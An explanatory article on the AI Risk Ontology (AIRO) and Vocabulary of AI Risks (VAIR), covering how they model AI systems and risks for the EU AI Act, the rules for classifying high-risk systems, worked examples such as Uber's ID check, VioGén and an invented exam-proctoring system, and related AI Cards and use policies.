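# The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR)

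## What AIRO and VAIR are and how they describe a risk

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) are open vocabularies for describing AI systems, their uses and the harm that may follow, in a form that software can process. AIRO contains a few dozen general concepts, such as "AI system", "purpose" and "impact", and the relations between them. VAIR provides about four hundred specific terms for those concepts. Both were designed with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) in mind, and take many definitions from it and from standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

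Under the Act, several parties have to exchange information about risk. The company that develops an AI system must record what the system is for, what might go wrong and what it has done about those risks. Whoever runs the system needs part of this record, and an authority may want to inspect all of it. If the records are free text, one company may write "applicant screening" where another writes "candidate triage" for the same use. Someone then has to interpret every document before they can search a thousand of them for that use, or check that each one names the people affected. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) adds that the information is extensive, that it has to keep up with rapid changes in systems and their components, and that the chain of companies behind a system is often complicated.

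Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan J. Pandit and Dave Lewis built AIRO and VAIR at the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital content technology with members at Trinity College Dublin and Dublin City University. The work was Golpayegani's doctoral project at Trinity, which Lewis supervised and Pandit co-supervised. The European Commission funded it through PROTECT, a Marie Skłodowska-Curie training network, and Science Foundation Ireland contributed through ADAPT. Since 2021 Golpayegani has also been a member of the European committee drafting technical standards for the Act. Anyone may reuse or modify AIRO and VAIR if they credit the source.

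### Facts that software can follow

Both vocabularies rely on RDF, the web standard for writing facts as subject, relation and object. Suppose that a firm sells CVSorter, an invented program that filters job applications. Three facts about it could look like this:

```
ex:CVSorter   rdf:type          airo:AISystem
ex:CVSorter   airo:hasPurpose   vair:JobApplicationFiltering
ex:CVSorter   airo:hasRisk      ex:MisjudgedCareerBreak
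```

The letters before each colon abbreviate a web address, so `airo:hasPurpose` is the same relation in every file that contains it. The firm defined the names that begin with `ex:`. The risk at the end of the third line can be the subject of further lines, which links separate facts into a graph.

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things that may appear in such a graph (classes) and the relations that can hold between them (object properties). It also specifies which classes are subclasses of others. VAIR places JobApplicationFiltering under Assessment, and Assessment under AIRO's general class Purpose. A program that searches for every system with an assessment purpose will therefore find CVSorter, even though the word "assessment" does not appear in the firm's file.

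A common way to decide what belongs in an ontology is to write competency questions, which people must be able to answer using the finished ontology. One of AIRO's is "Who is the deployer of the AI system?" An ontology without a class for deployers, or without a relation linking a system to its deployer, can't be used to answer this question and needs another term. Golpayegani wrote four sets of competency questions, on recognising high-risk systems, describing a system's intended purpose, documenting its risks and registering it in the EU's database. All four sets come from duties in the Act, and they explain a good deal about what the two vocabularies contain and leave out.

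### What the AI Act requires

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AIRO* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022), the conference paper that introduced the ontology, describes the Commission's original proposal as a pyramid with four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk systems. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. The description here follows the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

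A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU product law covers, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, including employment and law enforcement, and a system on the list is high-risk unless an exception applies. The entries are narrow and include, for example, filtering job applications but not every use of AI in an office. The same underlying model can be high-risk in one setting and not in another, so a description of the technology alone is not enough to determine a system's legal status. The Commission can also change the list.

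A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The firm behind CVSorter is a provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer.

Providers have most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires them to maintain a risk management system to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Article 11 requires them to draw up technical documentation, which assessors use to judge whether the system conforms to the Act. Both articles state what a provider must achieve but leave the method to European standards. Those standards were still unfinished when Golpayegani completed the thesis, so the team used ISO's existing standards on AI and on risk management.

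### A system, its use and its risks

One half of AIRO describes a system and its use, and the other describes risk. The relation `hasRisk` joins them. In the example, the second line falls entirely within the first half, and the third line connects the two halves.

The half about the system covers the techniques behind it, its components, its capabilities and the form in which customers get it, for instance as a service. It also covers the domain (the sector of use), the purpose and the locality (the kind of place where people use the system). Capability and purpose are separate. For example, facial recognition is a capability, and a company may build it into a system whose purpose is to check its workers' identity.

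AIRO also distinguishes between people whom everyday language tends to group together. For CVSorter, the deployer is the employer, the AI user is the recruiter who works with the program, and the AI subject is the applicant it ranks. An AI subject is any person, group or other entity that is subject to the use of an AI system or affected by it. Applicants may never see the program, so a record that mentioned only "users" would leave out the people it could harm most.

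The `hasRisk` relation links to a chain of four steps. A *risk source* is something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with other things. For CVSorter, it might be training data with hardly any successful applicants who had taken a career break. The *risk* is that the program misjudges people with such breaks. The *consequence* is the direct outcome: qualified applicants end up at the bottom of the ranking. The *impact* is the effect on people, society or the environment. Here, some applicants lose the chance of a job. AIRO connects the four steps with the relations `isRiskSourceFor`, `hasConsequence` and `hasImpact`. Two more relations link the impact to the people who suffer it and to the area it affects, such as the right to non-discrimination.

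Risk sources include hazards and threats, and may exploit a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system or one of its parts. Golpayegani deliberately put no restriction on the subject of the relation `hasRisk`, so a provider can attach the career-break risk to the training data alone rather than to the whole system. This helps if several products share that data.

A *risk control* is a measure against any step of the chain. In ISO's vocabulary, controls maintain or modify a risk. In AIRO, a control can detect, mitigate or eliminate a risk source, risk, consequence or impact, and each of the three actions has its own relation. Suppose the provider of CVSorter tests its training data for gaps, and the employer has a recruiter reread every low-scoring application. The test detects the risk source, and the rereading mitigates the consequence. With both controls in the graph, an auditor could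 query it for steps that have no control. The provider can also record the order of controls and that one is part of another.

Any of the four steps can have a *likelihood*, but only consequences and impacts can have a *severity*. Neither AIRO nor VAIR contains a scale for either property or a rule for combining them, so AIRO alone cannot rank risks. If two providers both write "high", a program can confirm that each has filled in the field, but not that they mean the same thing, which depends on an agreement outside the ontology.

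### Why consequence and impact are separate

Golpayegani separates the last two steps, which people would ordinarily treat as one, because the sources differ in whose interests they address. ISO's risk standards are written from the viewpoint of an organisation with objectives to meet, while the Act is about the health, safety and fundamental rights of people, many of whom have nothing to do with the organisation. Golpayegani cites Soler and colleagues, who had already given this difference as a reason why the ISO standards fit the Act badly.

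CVSorter shows why the separation is useful. The faulty ranking affects the employer's objectives by producing a weaker shortlist and perhaps a slower hire. A risk file that recorded only these effects would describe the recruitment problem well but leave out the rejected applicants, whom AIRO records separately.

AIRO's formal definitions separate consequences from impacts less cleanly than this account does. Impact is a subclass of Consequence, so a program that applies the class hierarchy will also treat every impact as a consequence. Anyone who wants to count only the direct outcomes has to filter out the impacts.

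AIRO's definition of risk takes uncertainty from ISO and the restriction to harm from the Act. ISO 31073, the standard for risk management vocabulary, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be welcome, so the chance that a product sells far better than planned is also a risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which excludes benefits. In AIRO, risk is "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm. People describe it through a chain of risk sources, consequences and impacts, and record likelihood and severity as information about that chain, whereas in the Act those two together make up the risk.

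The team used the Act's definition where it differs from ISO's, and used ISO only for terms that the Act leaves undefined. The source file, *AIRO* (Golpayegani, 2023), contains 46 classes of its own and 10 from other vocabularies. By the tally in the thesis, five of the 46 take their definitions from Article 3 of the Act, eight from ISO 31073, five from two other ISO documents on AI and one from an EU regulation on standards. The other 27 cite no outside source and rest on the team's authority alone. They include some of the most important classes, such as Purpose, Domain, AI Subject, Impact and Risk.

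The rule of precedence also changed the meaning of "AI user". In Golpayegani's *AIRO* version 0.2, from 2022, the term meant whoever uses a system under their own authority, because the Commission's proposal called this party the "user". The adopted Act calls them the "deployer". AIRO followed it, and "AI user" took on ISO's broader meaning of anyone who interacts with a system.

### From one ontology to two

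AIRO began in September 2021 as a single ontology containing both general concepts and specific terms. In the 2022 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues counted 276 classes and 45 object properties. The classes included 76 purposes, 47 risk sources, 18 controls and 18 consequences. Two of the risk sources were a biased training data set and data poisoning, an attack in which someone manipulates the data a model learns from.

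As the terms accumulated, the ontology became harder to manage and for others to reuse. Anyone who wanted only the general concepts had to take the whole list of purposes too. Meanwhile, the Act was going through Parliament and Council, and Golpayegani worked through seven successive texts of it between April 2021 and July 2024. The general concepts changed little in that time, mostly through new wordings of definitions from Article 3, but the drafts and new standards kept introducing new specific terms.

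The team therefore split the ontology along that line. AIRO kept the general concepts and now has 56 classes, 61 object properties and 3 data properties (relations to a plain value such as a date). Ten of the classes, nine of the object properties and all three data properties come from existing vocabularies, chiefly the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), maintained by a community group of the web standards body W3C, and a W3C vocabulary for data quality. VAIR took the specific terms and has 402 classes. If the Commission adds a use to Annex III, the new term goes into VAIR and AIRO need not change. A hospital or a bank could also write its own list of terms under AIRO's general concepts instead of using VAIR.

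VAIR's terms form 21 hierarchies, which Golpayegani arranges in five groups:

| Group | Hierarchies, with number of terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | techniques 17, capabilities 32, types of system 13, components 23, lifecycle phases 10, forms of supply 4, outputs 5 | 104 |
| Use of AI | purposes 118, domains 11, levels of automation 7, types of human involvement 6, modes of control over output 6 | 148 |
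| Risk | risk sources 44, consequences 4, impacts 5, controls 20, areas of impact 7 | 80 |
| Stakeholders | operators 17, AI subjects 17 | 34 |
| Documents and standards | documents 13, standards 23 | 36 |

Purposes make up 118 of the 402 terms in the table, while consequences and impacts together make up only nine, which is few for a vocabulary of AI risks. *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, the online documentation by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, lists purposes such as assessing creditworthiness, examining asylum applications, detecting prohibited behaviour during tests and many others that follow the entries of Annex III almost word for word. The team filled VAIR with the terms needed to answer its competency questions, above all those used to decide whether a system is high-risk. Golpayegani did not aim for an exhaustive list, reasoning that the existing work on AI risks was too extensive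 and that a common list would need agreement among its users.

Each VAIR term is both a class and a concept that can be used as a value. The provider of CVSorter can therefore use `vair:JobApplicationFiltering` directly, as in the example above, or create a narrower purpose, such as filtering applications for apprenticeships, and declare it a case of VAIR's term.

### Versions and upkeep

AIRO's source file is labelled version 1.0 and gives 25 May 2024 as the date it was last modified. The version number is not enough to identify the file, because an archived copy of Golpayegani's *AIRO* from July 2024 is also labelled 1.0 but still defines risk as "an uncertain event" and uses several different names. For example, the archived copy has the relation `modifiesEvent` for a control and the term "sphere of impact", while the source file has `modifiesRiskConcept` and "area of impact". A program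 that searches for one name will not find the other, so it would help anyone who publishes data in AIRO 1.0 to keep a copy of the file they used. Data from 2022 also use an older web address with AIRO in capitals, which RDF treats as different from the current lower-case address.

The documentation has small errors that matter because people copy names from it into data. In *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the online guide to the ontology, the entry for human involvement gives the address for the automation level. The guide's account of the exception to Annex III also follows a draft of the Act rather than the adopted text. In VAIR, the identifier of the term for identifying individuals contains a misspelling ("Identiftying"), so a user who spells it correctly will get no match.

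VAIR's documentation is labelled "version 1" and "Unofficial Draft", with a notice that it has no official standing. As of April 2025, its code repository, Golpayegani's *VAIR*, had no formal releases and was last changed on 12 November 2024. The readmes for this repository and for Golpayegani's *AIRO* name only Golpayegani as creator and maintainer. This is normal for a doctoral project, but it is a weak basis for records that a provider may have to keep for years. The team has proposed both vocabularies to the W3C group that develops DPV, which makes changes by consensus.

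## Two recorded incidents and the test for high-risk systems

CVSorter is an invented program. To try AIRO on real systems, Golpayegani and colleagues took two cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, and wrote a graph for each by hand. AIAAIC held more than 850 incidents at the time (July 2022), and they chose two that were topical and had detailed information available.

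One case is Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which used facial recognition to check that only the registered driver was using an account. Drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contract and their driver and vehicle licences. The system repeatedly failed to verify drivers from Black, Asian and other ethnic minorities. In the graph, the risk source is bias in the algorithm's training, and the risk is inaccuracy in identifying these drivers. The failed identifications are the consequence, unfair dismissal is the impact, and manual review is the control.

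The other case is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a perpetrator of gender violence is to assault the same victim again. The estimate helps determine whether the victim gets police protection. VioGén applies statistical models to a questionnaire that victims answer when they file a report, so ambiguous questions or bad timing can distort the result. Officers can raise a score that looks too low. In most cases, however, they trusted the score despite warning signs, a habit known as automation bias. The team recorded two risks:

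| Step | Inaccurate prediction | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Poor input data | (no information) |
| Risk | The prediction is inaccurate | Officers rely too much on the score |
| Consequence | A victim at risk remains unprotected | Officers do not change the score when they should |
| Impact | Assault on the victim | Assault on the victim |
| Control | Officers can change the score | (no information) |

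The officers can raise the score, which is meant to keep a bad prediction from leaving someone unprotected. Automation bias weakens this control, so the second risk is largely a failure of the safeguard against the first. The team's table connects the two chains only at the assault. AIRO could express the connection more directly, because anything, including a control, can be the subject of `hasRisk`. An auditor could then search for controls that have their own risks.

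### What public reports leave out

The table has two gaps because the public reports lacked the information. The severity of the impact is also missing for Uber. The team had listed more than forty items that belong in the technical documentation under Annex IV of the Act, but the results for the two incidents fill only fourteen rows because the team left out every row that was empty for both. The omitted items include the system's version, hardware, architecture and test reports, and the likelihood of any step in the chain.

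The missing likelihoods matter most, because the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity. An incident registry collects cases in which something went wrong. To turn a count of wrongly dismissed drivers into a probability, one would also need the number of checks Uber ran, which outsiders rarely know. The team chose these two incidents partly for their detail, so a typical entry probably has more gaps.

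Gaps can also make searches miss incidents. The SPARQL query that Golpayegani and colleagues printed for the high-risk test retrieves seven fields, and it returns a system only if all seven have a value. If it were run over a whole registry, it would leave out every incident missing any of those values, without warning. A registry's query would need to mark fields as optional, which SPARQL allows.

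The team argues that graphs like these would help people classify incidents and compare them over time. That is plausible, but two hand-made examples can't show it. Comparing incidents also requires common terms for harm, and VAIR has few. A more immediate use might be to treat the empty fields as a list of questions an authority should ask the provider.

### From seven questions to five

The same two incidents served as examples for the high-risk test. In 2022 the team broke the entries of Annex III down into seven questions, about a system's technique, domain, purpose, application, user, subject and environment of use. A year later, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, needed only five:

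1. In which domain is the system used?
2. What is its purpose?
3. What is its capability?
4. Who is its user (now "deployer")?
5. Who is the AI subject?

"Application" became "capability", and the questions about technique and environment disappeared. The question about technique was probably unnecessary because technique does not distinguish one Annex III use from another. In the Commission's proposal, it helped decide whether software counted as AI. The environment overlapped with the purpose. For VioGén, the 2022 table lists the "investigation of criminal offences" as an environment, while the later rules treat it as a purpose.

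The change from "user" to "deployer" also removed an ambiguity that had affected the 2022 examples. They listed the Spanish Interior Ministry as VioGén's user, but the driver as the user of Uber's check. Uber should have been the user under the proposal's definition, which depended on who had authority over the use.

The 2023 conference paper *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* used these core concepts to develop VAIR. In the accompanying slides, Golpayegani and colleagues advise providers to repeat the test if any of the five answers changes or the Commission amends Annex III.

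### Point 6(e) as a rule

Point 6(e) of Annex III covers AI systems for profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour. As a rule, the point combines five conditions:

| Concept | What point 6(e) requires |
|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement |
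| Purpose | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | Profiling |
| Deployer | A law enforcement authority, someone acting for it, or an EU institution, body, office or agency |
| AI subject | A natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) |

Golpayegani wrote such rules for Annex III in SHACL, the web standard for stating conditions that RDF data must meet. A validator program checks the data against a set of these conditions, called a shape, and gives details only where the data fail.

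If the shape listed the five conditions as requirements, a police profiling system that meets them all would pass, and every harmless system would produce an error. Golpayegani therefore put the conditions inside a "not", so the shape requires that a system does not meet all five together. A police profiling system violates this requirement, and the validator returns a message that names point 6(e).

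Golpayegani tested each shape on two synthetic descriptions, one of a system that the clause covers and one of a system that it does not. One set of shapes covers the adopted Act, and another covers the text agreed in November 2022 by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. A provider can check one description against both sets, and the same method could show which systems a future change to Annex III would affect. The choice of set also matters because a clause's position can differ between versions. In the 2023 slides, the example for point 6(e) is a system that assesses suspects' past criminal behaviour, which the adopted Act covers in point 6(d).

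People who don't write RDF can use a free web tool, the ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*. They choose a value for each of the five concepts from lists of VAIR terms. The tool turns the answers into a graph, runs the shapes on it, and shows whether the system is high-risk, with a report. According to its page, the tool offers only guidance and does not check for practices that the Act prohibits. The page lists a licence that excludes commercial use, but the code repository, Golpayegani's *Is My AI System High Risk?*, uses the MIT licence, which allows it. A company that wants to build on the tool should ask which licence applies.

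### Where the printed rule goes wrong

The 6(e) shape that Golpayegani printed relies on class conditions, such as "the deployer is a law enforcement authority". SHACL applies a class condition to every value in a field, so an empty field passes because there is nothing to check, and a field with several values fails if even one doesn't match. Inside a "not", an empty field can therefore cause a false alarm, and a single mismatch among several values can cause a miss.

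Suppose that a police force uses CaseProfiler, another invented program, to profile suspects in fraud investigations:

| Description | Result of the printed shape | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CaseProfiler, with one matching value in each field | Flagged under 6(e) | Correct |
| A hospital's scheduling program, with all fields filled in | Not flagged | Correct |
| Any AI system, with all five fields empty | Flagged under 6(e) | False alarm |
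| CaseProfiler, with a bank as a second deployer | Not flagged | Miss |
| CaseProfiler, with companies as further AI subjects | Not flagged | Miss |

A file stating only that CVSorter is an AI system would thus trigger the message about police profiling. It would also trigger every other shape made up only of such conditions. Because the message names a specific clause, nobody reading it would learn that the real problem is missing information. Flagging the system could still be defended as caution, since a system about which nothing is known might be high-risk.

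The misses are more serious, because a provider may take the absence of a warning as clearance. They are also realistic. The 2022 table gives VioGén two domains, law enforcement and public service, and two purposes, assessing the risk of repeated violence and determining access to police protection. If a file lists these as separate values, and the rules for points 6(a) and 5(a) have the same form as the printed one, the rule on policing would fail on the public-service values and the rule on public assistance would fail on the policing values. The system would then not be flagged under either point, even though it falls under both.

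A third problem is how the test determines a match. Under a draft of the SHACL standard (W3C, 2017), a value is an instance of a class only if the graph contains the necessary type and subclass statements. A file that uses one of VAIR's narrower terms therefore also needs the relevant part of VAIR's hierarchy. If a provider uses a VAIR term directly as a value, as in the CVSorter example, the term matches its own class only if the graph also declares it an instance of itself. The test would skip a file that uses AIRO's 2022 web address, because the shape applies only to systems in the current AISystem class.

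These faults can be repaired. SHACL can require that at least one value match, so additional values would no longer cause misses. But then an empty field would not match, and an empty file would be classified as not high-risk. A separate check should therefore report missing fields first. Golpayegani chose SHACL partly because it can check that required information is present, but the printed shape doesn't do so. The published rule files, or the software that runs them, could contain such a check. The web tool prompts for a value for each concept, which deals with empty fields. The two synthetic descriptions per rule would expose these faults only if one of them had an empty field or several values.

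### What the five answers leave to judgement

The result of even a correct shape depends on the values people enter and the exact wording of the law, as Uber's check shows. Golpayegani and colleagues first matched the check to point 1(a), on biometric identification, and point 4(b), on decisions about work relationships, such as ending a contract. By 2025 Golpayegani matched it only to point 4(b), probably because the adopted point 1(a) covers *remote* biometric identification and excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Uber's check compared a driver with the registered holder of one account. The 2022 shape for point 1 checked only whether the purpose was biometric identification, omitting the restriction to remote systems that was already in the proposal.

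The official guidance supports the team's conclusion about VioGén. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the European Commission, places police assessments of domestic-violence risk under point 6(a).

The same page shows how hard the question about capability can be. A program that classifies people as potential extremists from their online posts falls under point 6(e), but one that searches police case files for crimes by the same offender does not. Police use both programs to help with investigations, so the result depends on whether the program profiles people. Users of the web tool have to make this difficult legal judgement themselves when they choose a capability. The tool can then apply the rule consistently and name the clause.

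*EU AI Act's High-Risk & Prohibited AI Use Cases*, a proposed student project at Trinity College Dublin, would build on the five concepts to turn examples from the Commission's guidelines into a searchable graph. These examples would be a harder test for the rules than synthetic pairs, because many are near misses.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system that matches an entry in Annex III is not always classed as high-risk. The online guide, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, gives two exceptions. One is for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The other is for small providers that use their own systems to assess creditworthiness or to price health and life insurance.

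The adopted Act contains neither exception in that form. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and at least one of four conditions applies:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
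- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Small providers get no general exception. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning and register the system.

The exception in Article 6(3) makes no difference for point 6(e), because profiling is part of the rule itself. VioGén cannot use it either, since the AI Act Service Desk considers that such risk assessments involve profiling. For other systems, the five questions are not enough. One of the Service Desk's examples is a program that checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk assessment form. It falls under Annex III but is exempt because its task is procedural and preparatory. None of the five questions covers this, so a provider who gets the answer "high-risk" from the tool still has to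 check whether the exception applies.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding three paragraphs about products to Article 6. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aspects unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count. A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not make its AI high-risk. The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the Act applies only in a limited way.

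The amendment did not change Article 6(3) or the list in Annex III, so it does not require changes to the shapes, which cover only Annex III. Golpayegani revised the tool's code in September 2024, after the adopted Act entered into force. Golpayegani has suggested that others could extend the tool to products, and anyone who did so would now have to include the new paragraphs.

The dates changed more. The duties for systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

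Systems already in use before the relevant date are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. VioGén would therefore have to comply by then even if its design stays the same. A private company could keep using an older system like Uber's check without meeting these duties as long as its design did not change significantly.

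## An exam-proctoring system: documentation, use policy and registry entry

The descriptions of Uber's check and VioGén had gaps because outsiders wrote them from public reports. A provider would know far more about its own system. To try AIRO and VAIR on a complete description, Golpayegani invented a third system, Proctify, with researchers from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's internal research service. The JRC researchers had practical experience of developing facial analysis systems and assessing them legally.

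Proctify watches students through a webcam during online exams. A toolkit from another company measures head position, gaze direction and the position of points on the face. AIEduX, the fictional provider, has trained a model that uses these measurements to detect suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. The system then raises an alarm, and an instructor decides what to do. Point 3(d) of Annex III covers the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests, so Proctify would very probably be high-risk.

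In the scenario, AIEduX has identified several risks. Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin and may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It raises more false alarms and misses more incidents when a health condition or disability affects a student's facial behaviour. Instructors may also trust the alarms too much. These problems could harm students' mental health, careers, and rights to dignity and non-discrimination. AIEduX's controls include diverse training data, frequent accuracy tests, expert proctors and clear instructions for responding to an alarm.

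The team made up the facts about Proctify as well as the vocabularies, so the example can show that the parts work together. It can't show whether AIRO can represent everything a real provider would need to record, or how long the work takes. Golpayegani acknowledges in the thesis that the tools have been tried on only a few examples, and that real cases of compliance with the Act may not appear for several years.

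### Querying the description

Golpayegani published an AIRO file for Proctify and a set of SPARQL queries that retrieve facts from such files. Most of the queries return values, such as the provider's name. Others return only true or false, which suits an auditor who wants to know whether something is present. One of these checks whether there is a logging measure (a record of events that the system keeps) against harm to the right to non-discrimination. It works in four steps:

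1. Find an AI system that has a risk.
2. Follow the chain from the risk to its consequence and on to the impact.
3. Keep only impacts on the right to non-discrimination.
4. Look for a logging measure that acts on the risk, the consequence or the impact.

If AIEduX logged every alarm to compare error rates between groups, and recorded the log as a control on the risk for students with darker skin, the result would be true. The query does not check risk sources, although AIRO allows controls on them, so the result would be false if the company recorded the same log as a control on unrepresentative training data. It would also be false if AIEduX kept a log but forgot to record it as a control.

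A result of "true" confirms only that the file contains a logging measure, not that the measure works. In a graph of a hundred systems, the query returns "true" even if only one system has such a measure. An auditor would do better with a query that returns the name of each system and its measures.

Another query retrieves the five concepts for the high-risk test. The Proctify file lists three purposes and two kinds of AI subject, students and other people in the room. SPARQL returns every combination, so the result has six rows, which software must merge before it can fill in a form. Two of the purposes, "facial behaviour analysis" and "video analysis", describe what the system can do, so they would fit better under capability. If the rule for exam monitoring has the same form as the printed rule for police profiling, it would fail to match Proctify because of these two extra purposes.

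Queries can also change a file, for example when a provider replaces a control that no longer works, and they can help bring in information from elsewhere. In one example, a query finds the address of a model's documentation on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and a short program then reads the model's licence from there. The provider therefore doesn't have to copy the licence into its own file, where it might go out of date.

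### What an AI Card contains

Technical documentation is long, and parts of it are confidential. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, therefore proposed a one-page visual summary of an AI system in a particular use, with an AIRO file behind it. The card has nine parts:

| Part | What it covers | In Proctify's file |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Version, form of supply, techniques, provider and developer | Version 1.0.2, software that uses deep learning, from AIEduX |
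| Intended use | The five concepts and the locality | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests at a university |
| Key components | Models, data sets, other software and hardware | The facial analysis toolkit, AIEduX's model and its training data |
| Data processing | Kinds of processing, their legal basis and the source of the data | Facial video as input |
| Human involvement | Whether users and AI subjects are active, informed and able to control the output | Instructors as users, students and other people in the room as AI subjects |
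| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk by area, and kinds of control | Inaccuracy for darker skin, with bias testing as a control |
| Quality | A chart of qualities such as accuracy and robustness | Measures of how reliable the alarms are |
| Planned changes | What will change, how often and why | A change of model |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and codes of conduct | Data protection law and two ISO standards |

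The part on human involvement separates intended AI subjects, such as students taking the test, from unintended ones, such as a flatmate who walks into the room. The card also shows whether people can challenge, correct or reverse the system's output, or opt out of it. This information matters to a student who has been wrongly flagged, and a description of the technology alone would not include it.

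The risk profile shows that risks to fundamental rights exist and which kinds of control the provider applies, but the details are in the AIRO file. A student who saw only the card would not learn that glasses may cause false alarms. The card links to the file, so a provider that wants to keep the details confidential would have to restrict access to the file or publish a shortened version.

The Act also requires the Commission to produce a simplified documentation form for small companies, and Golpayegani suggests that the card could help with its design. The need for such a form has grown because the 2026 amendment also simplified documentation for somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

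### What the technical documentation still needs

An AI Card cannot replace the technical documentation under Annex IV of the Act. Golpayegani's thesis states that AIRO and VAIR cover only part of what the annex requires and do not model activities and processes over a system's life.

The file for Proctify, for example, lists bias testing as a control and can contain a measurement of accuracy. Annex IV also requires the testing procedures, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. To represent these, a vocabulary would need terms that describe the test as an event, including who planned it, who ran it, what they found and what they changed as a result. The same gap arises with Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. An authority would want to compare the monitoring plan with what the provider did, but AIRO cannot represent the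 two as linked activities.

A provider could combine AIRO with another vocabulary for processes, or keep these records as ordinary documents and link to them. Software could find the linked documents but not check their contents.

### What experts and survey participants thought

Three JRC researchers developed the card with Golpayegani, mainly during a six-week visit. The team discussed it with nine other JRC experts, in fields including digital policy, cybersecurity, standards and AI transparency, and revised the layout four times in response. The experts gave advice during the design, which was not an independent test of the card. The researchers spoke for themselves, not for the Commission.

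An anonymous survey then collected 50 responses in three rounds, from 23 master's students at Dublin City University, 18 members of the ADAPT Centre and 9 people from industry, policy and standards work. About 30 percent of the students held notable positions in companies or other organisations. But 41 of the 50 participants came from Pandit's university or the research centre that created the card, so they may have been more favourable than outsiders.

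Most participants (86%) rated the visual card useful or very useful for presenting key information about a system and its risks. Most also considered the machine-readable version at least partly useful for automated tools, for a common language about risk and for structuring the EU's register of systems. Of these three uses, participants rated the common language most favourably. Golpayegani and colleagues reported that 4 of the 23 participants in the student round saw no value in the card for communicating with the public.

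The survey measured usability with the System Usability Scale, which consists of five positive and five negative statements that people rate from 1 to 5. If *P* is the sum of the ratings for the positive statements and *N* the sum for the negative ones, the score is

2.5 × (20 + *P* − *N*),

which gives a number from 0 to 100. The mean was 62.95. Golpayegani considers this fairly good for a static design without an interactive interface, but it is below 68, the figure that usability researchers commonly use as an average. The students' mean was 66.30, so the other 27 participants must have averaged about 60. Participants tended to agree that the card was easy to use (3.7 out of 5), but also that people would need technical support to use it (3.46).

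Participants gave these scores after seeing an introduction and Proctify's card, so the scores reflect expectations more than experience. Golpayegani did not test how easily people can fill in a card themselves, because the project concentrated on generating cards automatically. Someone must still write the AIRO file from which the software would generate the card, which is probably harder than filling in the card.

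In response to some of the written comments, the team added the legal basis for data processing, the source of the data, the hardware and a link to the system's entry in the EU database. Other criticisms are harder to resolve within one page. One participant found the cards "too simplistic but at the same time too busy". Another pointed out that "fundamental rights" covers many different rights and that a tick beside a control does not show whether the control works. A third objected that the card makes risk look like a single uniform scale.

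Commenting on the machine-readable version, one participant warned that developers could easily hide problems if nobody audits their claims. Another expected searches across systems to be difficult because providers define many names themselves. The Proctify file illustrates the second problem, because AIEduX would have made up the names for both the risk to people with darker skin and the bias test. A program can recognise them as a risk and a control, but it cannot tell that another company's "skin-tone error" is the same risk. VAIR has few terms for particular harms, so this difficulty would affect most files.

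### A policy for using Proctify

A provider also has to make clear its system's "intended purpose", which under the Act includes the context and conditions of use. *AIUP* (Golpayegani, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) proposed writing this as a policy in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard for stating what people may, must not and must do with something. AIUP, short for AI Use Policy, is a profile of ODRL, meaning it adds terms for a particular field. Providers can use it to make offers, deployers to make requests, and both to record an agreement.

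The sample policy is an offer from AIEduX:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Deploying Proctify |
| Domain | Education |
| Purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
| AI subjects | Students |
| Duty of the deployer | Training users, to reduce over-reliance on the output |

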